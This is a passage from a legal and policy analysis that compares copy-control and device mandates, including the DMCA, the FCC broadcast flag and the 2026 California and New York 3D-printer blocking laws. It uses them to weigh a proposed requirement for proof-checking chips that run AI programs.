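1. A *digital audio recording device* is a machine of a type sold to individuals whose recording function is designed or marketed mainly for making "digital audio copied recordings".
2. A *digital audio copied recording* is a digital copy of a "digital musical recording", made either directly from one or indirectly from a transmission such as a radio broadcast.
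3. A *digital musical recording* is an object that contains only sounds and material incidental to them, such as a compact disc. An object that also contains computer programs doesn't count.

The Rio could copy only from a computer's hard drive. A hard drive normally contains word processors and other programs, so it isn't a digital musical recording, however many songs are on it. The Act therefore didn't cover the Rio's copies, and the Rio wasn't a digital audio recording device.

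The RIAA argued that the Rio could still copy a transmission indirectly, since someone might record a song from the radio, put it on a computer and then move it to the Rio. O'Scannlain rejected this because it would make the Act restrict indirect copies of radio broadcasts but not direct ones. He read the definition as covering a device that itself records from a transmission, which the Rio couldn't do.

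Computers don't have to contain SCMS either, because their recording function is mainly for data and programs. The trial judge had worried that any manufacturer could escape the Act by passing music through a computer first. O'Scannlain accepted that this might be true but thought the Act was "expressly designed to create this loophole". Diamond had submitted a sworn statement from a participant in the negotiations over the Act, and said the computer industry would have fought the bill if it had covered computers.

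Adding SCMS to the Rio would also have achieved little, because MP3 files generally carried no copy codes and an SCMS recorder treats music without a code as an original. O'Scannlain described the music as "laundered" by passing through the computer. Even without SCMS, the Rio allowed less copying than SCMS would, since it couldn't send its files to another device.

The Rio fell outside the Act because of the Act's wording. Until shortly before the ruling, downloading a single song took hours, so the exception for computers did the record companies little harm. MP3 compression then cut file sizes to about a twelfth, and the exception soon covered much of the copying that worried the companies.

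A law that required proof checks in chips "primarily designed" to run AI could have the same problem, since a general-purpose microcontroller is designed to run whatever firmware its buyer writes. Laundering would be less of a problem, because chip A does not run a program that has lost its proof, whereas SCMS allows copying of music that has lost its code.

### Section 1201(c)(3) and devices that ignore a signal

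The DMCA, the 1998 law under which Lexmark sued Static Control, is much broader than the 1992 Act, but its general bans concern circumvention. Under the text in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, people may not circumvent a measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a film. Companies may not sell tools for circumventing either access controls or copy controls. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 of Title 17* explains that the law does not ban the act of circumventing copy controls, although the copying that follows may infringe copyright.

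A recorder that ignores a copy marker doesn't fit these bans well. A measure controls access only if people must apply some information or process, with the copyright owner's authority, to access the work, and nobody needs the marker to play unscrambled music. A tool that circumvents copy controls is illegal if that is its main purpose, if it has little other commercial use, or if its seller markets it for circumvention, but an ordinary recorder has many other uses.

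A copyright owner might still argue that the recorder "avoids" the marker, since the DMCA's definition of circumvention includes avoiding a measure. Section 1201(c)(3) helps the manufacturer by providing that designers of consumer electronics, telecommunications and computing products need not "provide for a response to any particular technological measure" or choose parts that respond to one. This applies only if the product does not otherwise violate the bans on selling circumvention tools.

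Streambox lost a case because of this condition. RealNetworks sold software for sending music and video over the internet. Its server sent a file only after an authentication exchange called the Secret Handshake, which was meant to ensure that RealNetworks' own player was receiving it. The player then read a marker called the Copy Switch and let the user save the file only if the owner had allowed it. Streambox's program imitated the player to get through the handshake, then ignored the Copy Switch and saved the file.

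Streambox argued that section 1201(c)(3) allowed it to ignore the switch. In *RealNetworks, Inc. v. Streambox, Inc.*, Judge Peckham (2000) held that getting past the handshake violated the DMCA regardless of what the program did about the switch. She ordered Streambox to stop selling the program while the case continued. She contrasted it with GetRight, which downloaded the same kind of file from ordinary web servers and circumvented nothing because they required no handshake.

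Peckham also found that Streambox's program circumvented the Copy Switch. Lecture slides published by USENIX, a computing association, criticized the ruling for making section 1201(c)(3) meaningless as a protection against design mandates. That criticism may go too far, because the program could reach the switch only by first deceiving the server. The ruling doesn't settle whether a product could lawfully ignore a marker in a file anyone could open.

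A later case over fonts came closer to that question. Many font files contain "embedding bits", which indicate whether software may include the font in a document. The owners of about 3,300 fonts sued Adobe over its Acrobat software in *Agfa Monotype Corp. v. Adobe Systems, Inc*, which Judge Leinenweber decided in 2005. According to Devroye's *Adobe versus Agfa*, the owners objected that Adobe's software did not obey the bits, but the court found that the bits don't effectively control access to a protected work.

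Chip B resembles GetRight when its owner loads an unencrypted program, because it has nothing to bypass. It would resemble Streambox's program only if it falsely identified itself as chip A to get an encrypted AI model from a server.

### Section 1201(k) and the video recorder

The same part of the DMCA contains one exception to this freedom of design. According to the law professor Seltzer, it requires analog video recorders to comply with Macrovision, a copy-protection system for films on tape.

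A video recorder has an automatic gain control circuit, which adjusts the recording level to the strength of the incoming signal. Macrovision added strong pulses to parts of the signal that a television doesn't display. The pulses made the circuit turn the level down, so the copy was dark or unsteady, while a television still showed the original tape normally.

Macrovision therefore depended on how other companies built their recorders. A company could design a gain control circuit that ignored the pulses, perhaps just to get a steadier picture. Its recorder would make clean copies of protected films, and the company could cite section 1201(c)(3) in its defense.

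Section 1201(k) closed this gap for several kinds of recorder. From April 2000, nobody could make, import or sell a new VHS recorder "unless such recorder conforms" to the gain control technology. A recorder conforms if it detects the technology and does not record, or if its copy shows a "meaningfully distorted or degraded display". The manufacturer can use any circuit that produces one of these results, and an inspector can test a recorder by trying to copy a protected tape and watching the result.

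Under section 1201(k)(5), selling a recorder that doesn't conform counts as violating the ban on copy-control circumvention tools. Section 1201(c)(3) protects only products that don't violate that ban, so it doesn't protect these recorders, and the two provisions don't conflict. In effect, Congress treated a recorder's failure to obey the signal as circumvention. The same penalties apply, with damages of $200 to $2,500 per device and, for a first willful violation for profit, up to five years in prison and a $500,000 fine.

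Congress also anticipated that companies might remove the response to the copy-control signal before the main duty began. From the day the DMCA became law, a manufacturer could not redesign a conforming VHS model so that it no longer conformed. For recorders using Beta, an older format that had nearly disappeared, the duty would start only if US sales reached 1,000 recorders in a calendar year.

The law required manufacturers to make recorders respond to the signal, but it also limited copyright owners. They could use the technology on films sold on tape, pay-per-view programs and subscription channels, but not to stop people from recording ordinary free broadcasts, which many viewers had bought their recorders to do.

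Section 1201(k) exempted professional recorders and used recorders that had been legal when new. The largest gap came from its definition of an analog video cassette recorder, which covers only machines that record on magnetic tape in an analog format. Congress had included a general category for analog cassette recorders outside the named formats, but it did not cover machines that recorded to a disk. The first television recorders with hard disks went on sale in 1999, before the main duty took effect. As viewers moved from tape to disks, section 1201(k) applied to fewer and fewer recorders.

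### The broadcast flag

The third attempt concerned digital television. In November 2003, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US broadcasting, adopted a rule that would have made receivers obey the *broadcast flag*, a short code that broadcasters could choose to include in their signal. The flag did not encrypt the program, so a receiver that ignored it would show the program normally and could pass it on without restriction.

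The FCC's *Digital Broadcast Content Protection* (2003) applied the duty to sellers of both finished receivers and one of their components, the demodulator. It defined a *demodulator* as a component, or set of components, designed to turn a digital television signal into a stream of data. From July 1, 2005, a company that made or imported demodulators could sell them only inside products that obeyed the flag, or to buyers who had promised the FCC in writing to follow the same rule. These promises would be public.

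This wording would have worked well against a compatible chip. It defined a demodulator by what the component was designed to do, so a replacement sold under another company's name still counted as one. The replacement's maker could not avoid the rule by leaving flag detection to the next company, because that company had to promise to include it.

The rule also covered programs that a receiver had not checked for the flag. It called them "unscreened" and restricted what the receiver could do with them in much the same way as with flagged programs. For example, a receiver could send them to an analog output or to an approved digital output that prevented redistribution, but it couldn't put them on the internet without protection. A manufacturer therefore gained no freedom by skipping the check. SCMS, by contrast, had treated music without a code as an original.

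The FCC's standard for tamper resistance required only that ordinary users be unable to defeat the protection with widely available tools. These included soldering irons and debuggers but not devices made specially for circumvention. The microcontrollers that Obermaier and colleagues broke might have met this standard, because the researchers used cheap equipment but were not ordinary users.

Even if the rule had survived, it would not have covered receivers made before it took effect. Digital video recorders, DVD players and computers without digital tuners were also exempt, according to TV Technology's *FCC Adopts Anti-Piracy Protection For DTV* (2003). The rule also permitted analog outputs, which people could use to make copies without the flag. But TV Technology's *The Impact of the FCC's Broadcast Flag on Demodulation* calls it surprising that the rule did not specifically exempt professional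 demodulators or test equipment. Congress had exempted professional recorders in both 1992 and 1998.

### American Library Association v. FCC

The American Library Association and eight other organizations sued the FCC over its broadcast flag rule in October 2004, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Copyright Protection of Digital Television*. The D.C. Circuit struck down the rule in May 2005, eight weeks before receivers had to comply.

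Congress had never told the FCC to control what people did with television programs after receiving them. The FCC relied instead on its *ancillary jurisdiction*, an implied power to regulate matters connected with its main duties. Judge Edwards (2005), in *Amer Library Assn, et al v. FCC, et al*, explained that the FCC can use this power only if the subject falls within its general authority over communication by wire or radio and the regulation is reasonably ancillary to a duty Congress has given it.

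The FCC failed the first condition. It argued that its authority covered receivers because the Communications Act of 1934 defines communication to include the "apparatus" used for it. Edwards replied that the definition covers only apparatus "incidental to" transmission. The flag played no part in transmitting or receiving a program and took effect only after the broadcast was complete, so the FCC was regulating receivers when they were not engaged in communication. The FCC had never claimed this power in its more than 70 years.

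The court struck down the rule because the FCC lacked the authority to issue it. It did not fault the rule's definition of a demodulator or its treatment of unscreened programs, and it did not decide whether the rule conflicted with copyright law or whether the FCC had justified it adequately. Congress could have adopted the same requirements itself, as it had for audio and video recorders.

The Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on whether to give the FCC the authority it lacked. The committee's chairman pointed out that manufacturers had already begun developing devices that obeyed the flag. Congress did not restore the rule, and the FCC deleted it as obsolete and without legal effect in *Broadcast Applications and Proceedings; Fairness Doctrine and Digital Broadcast Television Redistribution Control* (2011).

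A regulator that wanted to require proof checks could have the same problem. An agency might have clear authority over a chip's radio emissions or its export but none over which programs the chip runs after someone buys it. It would need a statute that covers the chip's behavior in use.

### Arguments for and against these mandates

The buyer of a recorder gains nothing from a copy limit, so if one manufacturer includes it voluntarily, customers can buy a rival's machine without it. A legal mandate protects a manufacturer that complies from losing sales to one that doesn't, at least among the products the law covers. This argument for a mandate applies equally to proof checks.

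Supporters also said the broadcast flag would protect free television. Film studios and broadcasters told the FCC that the best programs would move to better-protected pay services if anyone could put a digital broadcast on the internet. Edward Fritts, president of the National Association of Broadcasters, repeated the warning after the ruling, according to the Cato Institute's *broadcast flag burning*. The institute's commentator replied that the flag would protect the broadcasters' business model. The FCC conceded that the threat was "not imminent" but thought it should act before the damage began.

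Later events give this prediction little support. Full-power stations ended analog broadcasts in 2009, and free digital television continued without the flag. Many popular programs have since moved to paid streaming services, but this doesn't show that the flag would have kept them on free television, because those services also attract programs for other reasons, such as subscription income.

Opponents argued that the flag would raise costs, hold back new products and still fail to stop determined copiers. The Berkman Klein Center's *US Court of Appeals Strikes Down Broadcast Flag Regs* also raises the concern that devices would stop working with one another. According to the Federalist Society, the FCC had approved thirteen technologies for protecting flagged programs by August 2004. This suggests that approval could be quick, but manufacturers would still have needed it before using a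 new technology to protect those programs.

A more concrete objection was that the flag rule would block lawful uses. Librarians at North Carolina State University helped a professor put short clips from a Spanish-language talk show on a password-protected website for students. The FCC didn't dispute that this was legal, but the court found a substantial probability that the rule would prevent it. The flag also worked the same way on a new film as on a program whose copyright had expired, and two of the FCC's commissioners dissented in part because broadcasters could use it on such material. A proof check could similarly harm owners whose programs are safe but come without a proof.

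A copy-control mandate that covers 99% of recorders may still achieve very little, because a single unrestricted digital copy can spread to millions of people whose own recorders comply. Proof checks only partly share this weakness. An unproved program can spread just as easily, but a person still needs a chip without a check to run it. If large AI models need thousands of such chips, a rule that covers most of the supply could make unproved models much harder to run. The rule would do less to stop a program that can cause serious harm on a single cheap microcontroller.

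## California's 2026 law requiring 3D printers to screen designs

A 2026 California law would make 3D printers refuse every job until software has examined the design and found that it isn't a gun. Because printers would refuse unscreened designs, this is closer to a proof check than the recorder laws, which made machines respond to a signal that someone else had added to the music or film.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Firearm Printing Prevention Act, usually called AB 2047, on September 26, 2026. It bans the sale of 3D printers that do not screen designs, but the ban has no fixed starting date and may never start. Legislators rewrote the bill repeatedly, so many published descriptions are out of date. The final text appears in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026).

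### How a printer gets its instructions

A 3D printer builds an object from thin layers of plastic or another material. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), an analysis of the June version of the bill, describes the usual steps. The user starts with a digital model of the object. A program called a *slicer* divides the model into horizontal layers and converts them into code, which is mostly a long list of movements. The printer's firmware then follows this code.

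Many consumer printers run their firmware on a general-purpose microcontroller, often an STM32 or a compatible part such as the GD32F103 in the Anycubic Vyper. The microcontroller is on a control board that the owner can replace if it fails. The firmware is often open source, so anyone may read it, change it and share the result.

The June version described two places where the check could run. In a *firmware design*, the printer's firmware examines the code it receives and rejects a job that would make a gun. In an *integrated pre-print software design*, the slicer examines the model, and the printer accepts code only from that slicer.

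Screening in the printer is difficult because its processor is small and its firmware receives movement commands instead of a finished shape. A slicer usually runs on a much more powerful computer, but if it does the screening, the printer has to verify that the code came from an approved slicer. One solution is for the slicer to sign the code and the printer to check the signature. This resembles Necula and Lee's division of labor, except that the signature shows only who screened the file, not that the program obeys the policy, as a proof would.

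### What counts as firearm blocking technology

The law defines *firearm blocking technology* as "hardware, firmware, or other integrated technological measures" that can prevent the printer from starting any job until a detection algorithm has evaluated the file and determined that it would not produce a firearm or a device for converting a semiautomatic weapon into a machine gun.

Under this definition, the printer must treat an unscreened file like a file for a gun. The law therefore avoids the weakness of SCMS, which let recorders copy music that had no code.

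A detection algorithm is much less reliable than a proof checker. A correct checker never accepts an invalid proof, but software that compares shapes can block a harmless part or pass a dangerous one. The June version would have required the state to set acceptable rates for both kinds of error, though the state could not have required the software to catch every gun. The final law doesn't define the detection algorithm and leaves the performance standards to the California Department of Justice.

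### A ban that waits for ASTM

The Department of Justice can't set those standards until ASTM International acts. ASTM, formerly the American Society for Testing and Materials, is a private organization that publishes technical standards for many industries. The law sets out four steps:

1. By July 1, 2027, and every quarter after that, the department checks whether ASTM has published a standard for equipping printers with blocking technology.
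2. If it has, the department decides whether the standard demonstrates that the technology is feasible.
3. If so, the department has 24 months to publish its own rules or guidance, which may differ from ASTM's standard.
4. One year after the department publishes them, the sales ban begins.

If the department finds at time $t$, measured in months, that a suitable standard exists, the ban must begin by

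$$t + 24 + 12 = t + 36$$

The department can move faster, but it can't shorten the final year. The California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) reports that ASTM was expected to publish the relevant standards a few months before September 2028. On that schedule, the ban might not begin until mid-2031.

If ASTM has published nothing by July 1, 2029, the department no longer has to check. *California's AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened* (2026), an article in the 3D printing publication Fabbaloo, concludes that the law would then never come into operation. That is the likely outcome, but the law's text only ends the department's duty to check and doesn't clearly forbid it to act on a later standard.

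After Newsom signed the bill, Stevenson (2026) predicted in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement* that ASTM would never publish a standard because gun parts and harmless parts often have the same shape, and he called the law "effectively neutered". His prediction seems too confident, given what the committee had heard about ASTM's schedule. A standard could also specify how to test the software and how many detection errors to tolerate. But a published standard might not be enough, because the department would still have to find the technology feasible.

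Stevenson's publication had suggested that senators wanted to support a gun bill while leaving ASTM to kill it. The change also had a practical reason. The Public Safety Committee's staff had doubted that the department had the expertise to write the standards or even judge ASTM's, and had recommended allowing more time.

### What the legislature removed

The June version had fixed dates and much more detailed duties, most of which the final law lacks:

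| Subject | June 2026 version | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's attestation | Due by March 1, 2029 | Only if the department requires it |
| Public list of models | Due by June 1, 2029 | None required |
| Sales ban | From December 1, 2029 | One year after the department's rules |
| Private resale of older printers | Exempt | No exemption |
| Disabling the check | A crime if done to make firearms | No such offense |
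| Penalty for illegal sales | Up to $25,000 per violation | None stated |
| Printers made only for certain industries | Exempt | Exempt only if used exclusively to make entertainment props |

The attestation in the June version was a written statement to the Department of Justice that the manufacturer had installed and tested the check on each model. It was unrelated to the signed messages that chips can send. An earlier version would have had the state certify detection algorithms, according to the successive official summaries in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026). The final law provides only that the department "may" create a process for manufacturers to certify their own printers.

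Shops would have learned from the public list which models they could sell. A shop that had checked the list would also have had a defense if the printer turned out to lack the technology. Under the final law, shops will need another way to find out which models they can sell, unless the department decides to publish a list.

Owners may keep and use existing printers without adding the check, but the final law has no exemption for selling them. Once the ban starts, it will apply to anyone, including a private owner, who sells a printer without the technology or transfers one "for consideration". Udinmwen (2026), in *California's new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology*, reported more broadly that existing machines would be exempt. The department can create exceptions consistent with the law's purpose, and used printers would be an obvious candidate.

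The proposed criminal offense covered anyone who knowingly disabled or circumvented the check and intended to manufacture firearms, and anyone who knowingly sold or distributed a modified version of a listed printer and intended to facilitate illegal gun manufacture. The Public Safety Committee's staff asked whether "circumvent" might cover any modification of a printer, but thought the intent requirement would protect hobbyists. The official summaries indicate that legislators removed the offense in July. Making a gun on a 3D printer without a state manufacturer's license remains a crime in California.

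AB 2047 therefore bans omission but has no rule of its own against circumvention. The DMCA generally does the opposite.

Legislators also dropped the sales ban for part of August. The August 17 version required the department to publish performance standards but didn't ban the sale of printers that failed them. An amendment on August 28 restored the ban, and both houses passed the bill three days later. The final Assembly vote was 60 to 18, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2047* (2026).

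The restored ban has no penalty. The state might be able to enforce it through other laws, such as California's general law against unlawful business practices, but AB 2047 no longer includes the June version's right for injured people to sue.

### Does the ban cover kits, boards and firmware?

The final law makes it illegal to sell "a three-dimensional printer" that lacks the required check. It uses the definition of a printer in a Civil Code section that the legislature added through *Assembly Bill No. 1089* (LegiScan, 2023). The same act extended a Penal Code section to printers. That section defines a 3D printer as a computer-aided device that can produce an object from a digital model by fusing layers of "a resin or similar material". A court would probably interpret the two sections the same way.

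Nothing in AB 2047 refers to kits, control boards, microcontrollers or firmware distributed separately. On the most natural reading, the ban applies as follows:

| Item sold | Covered? |
|---|---|
| New printer | Yes |
| Used printer | Yes, unless the department creates an exception |
| Complete printer kit | Unclear |
| Control board | Probably not |
| Microcontroller | Almost certainly not |
| Firmware | Probably not |

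A control board can't produce an object without motors, a frame and a print head. Neither can a microcontroller, and firmware isn't a device. A repair shop that replaces the broken board in a customer's printer has sold a part and labor, but a shop that buys, rebuilds and sells an old printer has sold a printer, so the ban applies.

Kits are harder to classify. A company that advertises a 3D printer in kit form would struggle to convince a court that it was selling something else. But the definition requires a device "capable of producing" an object, and the parts can't do that until someone assembles them.

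US gun law has faced the same question of whether a kit counts as the finished product. In 2022 the federal firearms agency extended its definition of a firearm to kits that a buyer can readily turn into a working gun, and in 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the rule in *Bondi v. VanDerStok*. The federal statute supported the rule because it covers weapons that "may readily be converted" to fire. California's definition of an unfinished gun part likewise covers one that "may readily be completed". The Penal Code's definition of a printer has no such wording, so a seller of printer kits could argue that the legislature knew how to cover unfinished products and chose not to for printers.

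The Department of Justice may add definitions that ASTM's standard doesn't contain. It could use this power to clarify that a complete kit counts as a printer. Treating a bare control board as a printer would be much harder to defend, since the law bans only sales of printers. A court could strike down such a rule for going beyond the statute, as the D.C. Circuit did with the broadcast flag rule.

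The department could still affect boards indirectly through its standards for complete printers. For example, it might require a printer to reject firmware without an approved signature, or to stop working if it can't confirm that a replacement board performs the check. The duty would still fall on the printer's seller, but other companies' boards would work only if they met the standard. Printer manufacturers would then have a legal reason to block other companies' parts, as Lexmark did for commercial reasons. The repair groups iFixit and Repair.org were among the bill's opponents.

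The effect of replacing a microcontroller depends on where the check is. If it is in the firmware, a true drop-in replacement will run it too, so a printer company could switch from ST to GigaDevice during a shortage and still comply. If the check is a circuit inside the original microcontroller, a replacement could omit it, as chip B does. The law permits either approach, and the proposal for proof-checking chips relies on a circuit inside the chip.

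A legislature that wanted to cover components could follow the broadcast flag rule's approach to demodulators and cover any control board designed for a 3D printer. This wouldn't work well for the microcontroller, because the same part might go into a printer or a washing machine. Very few chips are designed specifically for printers, and a duty on every chip that could be used in one would affect millions of unrelated products.

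California also makes it illegal to knowingly, willfully or recklessly help someone manufacture guns unlawfully. This could apply to a person who supplies a board or firmware for that purpose. It wouldn't apply to a company that sells ordinary boards to ordinary customers, as most companies selling chips without a proof check would be doing.

### What the law asks of open-source developers

The final law has no open-source provision. Someone who publishes printer firmware for free isn't selling a printer, so the law gives them no direct duty. A company that sells a complete printer must meet the same standard whether its firmware is open source or not.

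The June version told the department to consider methods compatible with open-source designs, such as an authentication exchange between the software and the printer, provided they were at least as hard to defeat as the two main designs. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected in *We Can Still Stop California's 3D Printer Surveillance Scheme* (2026) that this helped only projects that added blocking software themselves, and that the standards were too vague and unrealistic for open-source developers to meet.

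Removing the provision and the criminal offense resolves part of this objection, but the department's standards could raise it again. The license for Marlin, a widely used open-source printer firmware, generally requires companies selling it in consumer products to let owners install modified versions. If the department required printers to reject modified firmware, a company might be unable to obey both the rule and the license, and would then have to stop using Marlin or get different terms from the people who wrote it.

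California allows lawsuits against people who distribute digital files for making guns, but AB 2047 exempts those who share them solely to develop or test blocking software.

### The case for stopping guns at the printer

Factory-made guns sold in the United States must have serial numbers, which help the police trace them, and licensed dealers must run background checks on buyers. A person who prints a gun at home avoids both. Supporters of AB 2047 argue that punishing people afterward comes too late. The bill's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it "stops these weapons at the source", according to *Newsom Signs Sweeping California Gun-Safety Package, Drawing Praise From Legislators and Advocates* (2026).

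The main evidence that the problem is growing comes from Everytown for Gun Safety, the gun-control group that sponsored the bill. It reported that police recoveries of 3D-printed guns rose by 1,000% between 2020 and 2024. *Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan and Everytown for Gun Safety Announce Legislation Requiring Safety Features* (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, 2026) says the data came from twenty cities. A 1,000% increase means police recovered eleven times as many in 2024 as in 2020, but the percentage doesn't show how many they recovered in 2020.

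State figures show a less steady trend for *ghost guns*, a broader category that includes any homemade gun without a serial number. California police recovered three in 2013 and nearly 11,000 in 2021. By 2023, recoveries had fallen 23%. These figures don't show the trend for printed guns, which could have increased while the total fell.

Some of the supporters' examples are stronger than others. In San Jose, investigators found a teenager with two printers and 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns. Bauer-Kahan also cited a raid in Santa Rosa where police seized three printers and 167 firearms, but 150 of the firearms had obliterated serial numbers, which suggests that most of them were made in a factory.

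Everytown says the necessary technology already exists. The Public Safety Committee's staff couldn't find any performance standards for it, so legislators had little basis for judging how well it worked. The condition that ASTM first publish a standard is a reasonable response to this uncertainty, but the state could wait years and get nothing.

### False matches, privacy and speech

A coalition of technology and civil rights groups told the Public Safety Committee that detection software would confuse simple shapes, toys and film props with gun parts. Fabbaloo gives the example of a gun barrel and an ordinary tube. The two may differ only in how the owner plans to use the part, which the file doesn't show.

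Even a low error rate could cause many false matches because so few print jobs are guns. Let $r$ be the share of jobs that would make a gun, $d$ the share of those that the software catches, and $a$ the share of harmless jobs that it blocks by mistake. The number of harmless jobs blocked for every gun blocked is

$$\frac{a(1-r)}{d\,r}$$

Suppose one print job in 100,000 is a gun and the software catches 90% of them. If it also blocks 1% of harmless jobs, it will stop about 1,100 harmless jobs for every gun it stops. If it blocks 0.01% of harmless jobs, the number falls to about 11. The department could favor software that looks for close matches to known gun designs, which should cause fewer false alarms but would miss more new gun designs.

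The coalition also argued that people with modest skills could get around the software. Supporters can reply that a check may still deter a teenager who has just downloaded a file, even if it doesn't stop a determined expert. The legislature had already accepted this limit in June, when it stopped requiring the check to resist a technically skilled user and required only that it substantially reduce foreseeable attempts to evade it. EFF took the change as an admission that the mandate wouldn't work. People also judge many other safety measures by whether they substantially reduce a problem, though this standard makes the benefit harder to measure and the burden on innocent users harder to justify.

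Another objection concerns privacy. The coalition said printers were too limited to screen files themselves, so owners would have to send every design to the manufacturer's servers. This would be a serious problem for a company printing a secret prototype. But slicers can run on the owner's computer, which might be able to screen designs locally. The final law permits either arrangement, and the department could protect privacy by requiring local screening where possible.

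Businesses also objected, including MatterHackers, which sells 3D printing equipment, and several aerospace companies. The final version may affect such companies more than the June version would have, because it drops the exemption for printers made for and sold only to certain industries. Everytown's *LEADING THE WAY* (2026) describes the law as covering consumer printers, but the text isn't limited to them. The words "resin or similar material" may exclude printers that fuse metal, which are mostly industrial machines. Manufacturers of other printers will have to comply or ask the department for an exception.

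The Judiciary Committee also considered whether forcing a company to include particular software might violate the constitutional protection against compelled speech. Courts have accepted that computer code can be speech but disagree about when. In 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that people who wanted to distribute gun files had to show that the code expressed ideas and didn't merely operate a machine. The committee thought blocking software was arguably functional but considered the law unsettled. A requirement to put a verifier in a chip could face the same challenge. The Third Circuit's reasoning would probably help the government, since a verifier's main purpose is to control what the chip runs.

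### New York's law and the other states

New York enacted its printer requirement in a budget bill four months before California. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on May 27, 2026, according to LegiScan's *NY S09005* (2026). New York's definition of blocking technology is almost identical to California's, but its law covers more machines and has clearer penalties.

The New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026) defines "three-dimensional printer" to include machines that build an object in layers and machines that cut one from a block of material. The cutting machines include computer-controlled mills, which California's definition leaves out even though people also use them to make gun parts. The New York law covers whole machines and, like California's, has no separate provision for control boards or microcontrollers.

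New York can issue its rules without waiting for ASTM. State agencies and the state university must convene a group of experts within 90 days, and the group has a year to recommend minimum standards. The state then has nine months to issue rules, and the sales ban starts a year after that. If every step took the full time allowed, and the first 90 days ran from Hochul's signature, the ban would begin around May 2029.

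The experts can stop this process by reporting that the technology isn't feasible. The state then doesn't have to issue rules until the experts change their minds, and the process has no final deadline. If ASTM publishes a standard, California may borrow from New York's rules when it writes its own.

The sales ban, in the New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026), applies to anyone who sells or delivers a printer without the technology, so it could cover a printer given away. The attorney general can ask a court to stop illegal sales and order refunds, and people who suffer damage can sue. Members of the gun industry, as New York law defines it, face a penalty of $5,000 per product. A buyer with both a state gunsmith license and a federal firearms license may get a printer without the check only after the attorney general approves the purchase.

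New York also restricted the distribution of gun files, with misdemeanor penalties instead of the felony charges first proposed, according to EFF's *Don’t Repeat NY’s 3D Printing Blunder* (2026). Legislators also dropped a proposed requirement that sellers deliver every printer in person, which would have made it much harder for people in rural areas to buy one.

New York was the first state to require blocking technology on 3D printers. When Newsom signed California's law, Everytown announced in a press release that California was the second. *California Mandates Safeguards Against 3D-Printed Guns* (Dbt2, 2026), a news forum post, links to the release. Washington and Colorado considered related bills, but neither appears to have enacted such a requirement by late September 2026. Fabbaloo's *New York Proposal to Regulate 3D Printers Could Disrupt Manufacturing* describes Washington's plan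 to ban sales of printers without blocking technology. According to EFF, Colorado legislators also dropped a proposal to criminalize access to gun files because of concerns about free speech.

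## Rules on the component itself: the EU Cyber Resilience Act and US limits on listed makers

The California and New York printer laws cover whole machines, so a company that sells only microcontrollers probably doesn't have to comply with either. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act does cover microcontrollers sold on their own. Its security requirements depend on what a product does, regardless of who makes it. Two US measures also cover components, but whether they apply depends on which company made the component.

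None of these rules requires a proof check. They are relevant because a law that did require one would have to apply to chip B as a component.

### How the Act covers a chip

*Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), the official text of the Cyber Resilience Act, applies to "products with digital elements" whose expected use includes a direct or indirect data connection to another device or a network. These products include hardware and software components that a company places on the market separately. A microcontroller normally exchanges data with other parts over wires, so almost any general-purpose one should qualify. Medical devices, motor vehicles and military products are among the exceptions.

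A company places a product on the market when, as part of its business, it first supplies the product for distribution or use in the EU, even if it charges nothing. The duties apply to each unit, not to the design. ST introduced the STM32F103 in 2007, but every unit it first supplies in the EU after the main duties begin will have to comply.

The Act holds the manufacturer responsible, meaning the company that markets the product under its own name or trademark. If that company is outside the EU, the importer must make sure that the manufacturer has assessed the product and that it carries the CE marking, which is the manufacturer's declaration that the product meets EU requirements. Distributors must also check for the marking, and a distributor that puts its own brand on someone else's chip takes on the manufacturer's duties. Tegmark and Omohundro did not discuss chip makers that don't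 follow their standard. These rules partly deal with such makers, because a foreign manufacturer usually needs an importer inside the EU.

The Act's main duties begin on December 11, 2027. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting, even in products they sold years ago. The European Commission's guidance on the Act, published on July 27, 2026, changed no duties or dates, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026).

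### Security on the user's behalf

The Act requires every product to have a level of security appropriate to its risks. More specifically, a manufacturer must, among other things, sell its product without known exploitable vulnerabilities, choose secure default settings, provide for security updates and protect stored data. The manufacturer assesses the risks, decides which of these specific requirements apply and explains in its documentation why any do not. It must also deal with new vulnerabilities during a support period of at least five years, unless people will use the product for less time.

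Nothing on the list requires a chip to refuse a program that its owner wants to run. The nearest requirement is to protect programs against changes "not authorised by the user", which would cover a hacker replacing a device's firmware. But an owner who installs an unproved program has authorized the change, so chip B can meet the requirement without a verifier.

Another requirement does protect outsiders, since products must minimize their negative effects on services that other devices provide. A regulator could argue that a chip that runs any software meets this requirement poorly, but the same argument would apply to nearly every computer on sale.

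The ban on known vulnerabilities could cause more trouble for existing chips. In 2028, a manufacturer still selling one of the microcontrollers that Obermaier and colleagues broke, with the flaw unfixed, will have to argue that attackers couldn't use the flaw in practice or that it doesn't matter for the chip's intended use. The first argument would be difficult because the attacks were cheap, though they required physical access to the chip.

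### Which chips need an outside assessment

The same security requirements apply to every product, but the Act demands stronger evidence for some categories than for others:

| Category | Microcontrollers in it | How the manufacturer shows that it complies |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Those without the listed security functions | It may assess its own product |
| Important, class I | Those with "security-related functionalities" | It may assess its own product if it fully applies a recognized standard or scheme; otherwise it needs an outside assessment |
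| Important, class II | Tamper-resistant ones | Outside assessment or certification |
| Critical | Secure elements, such as the chips in payment cards | Certification if the Commission requires it; otherwise as for class II |

In an outside assessment, an independent organization examines either the design or the manufacturer's whole quality system. EU countries are supposed to try to have enough of these organizations by December 11, 2026. In *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, an account of the July guidance, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard advises manufacturers to book assessments early because capacity is limited.

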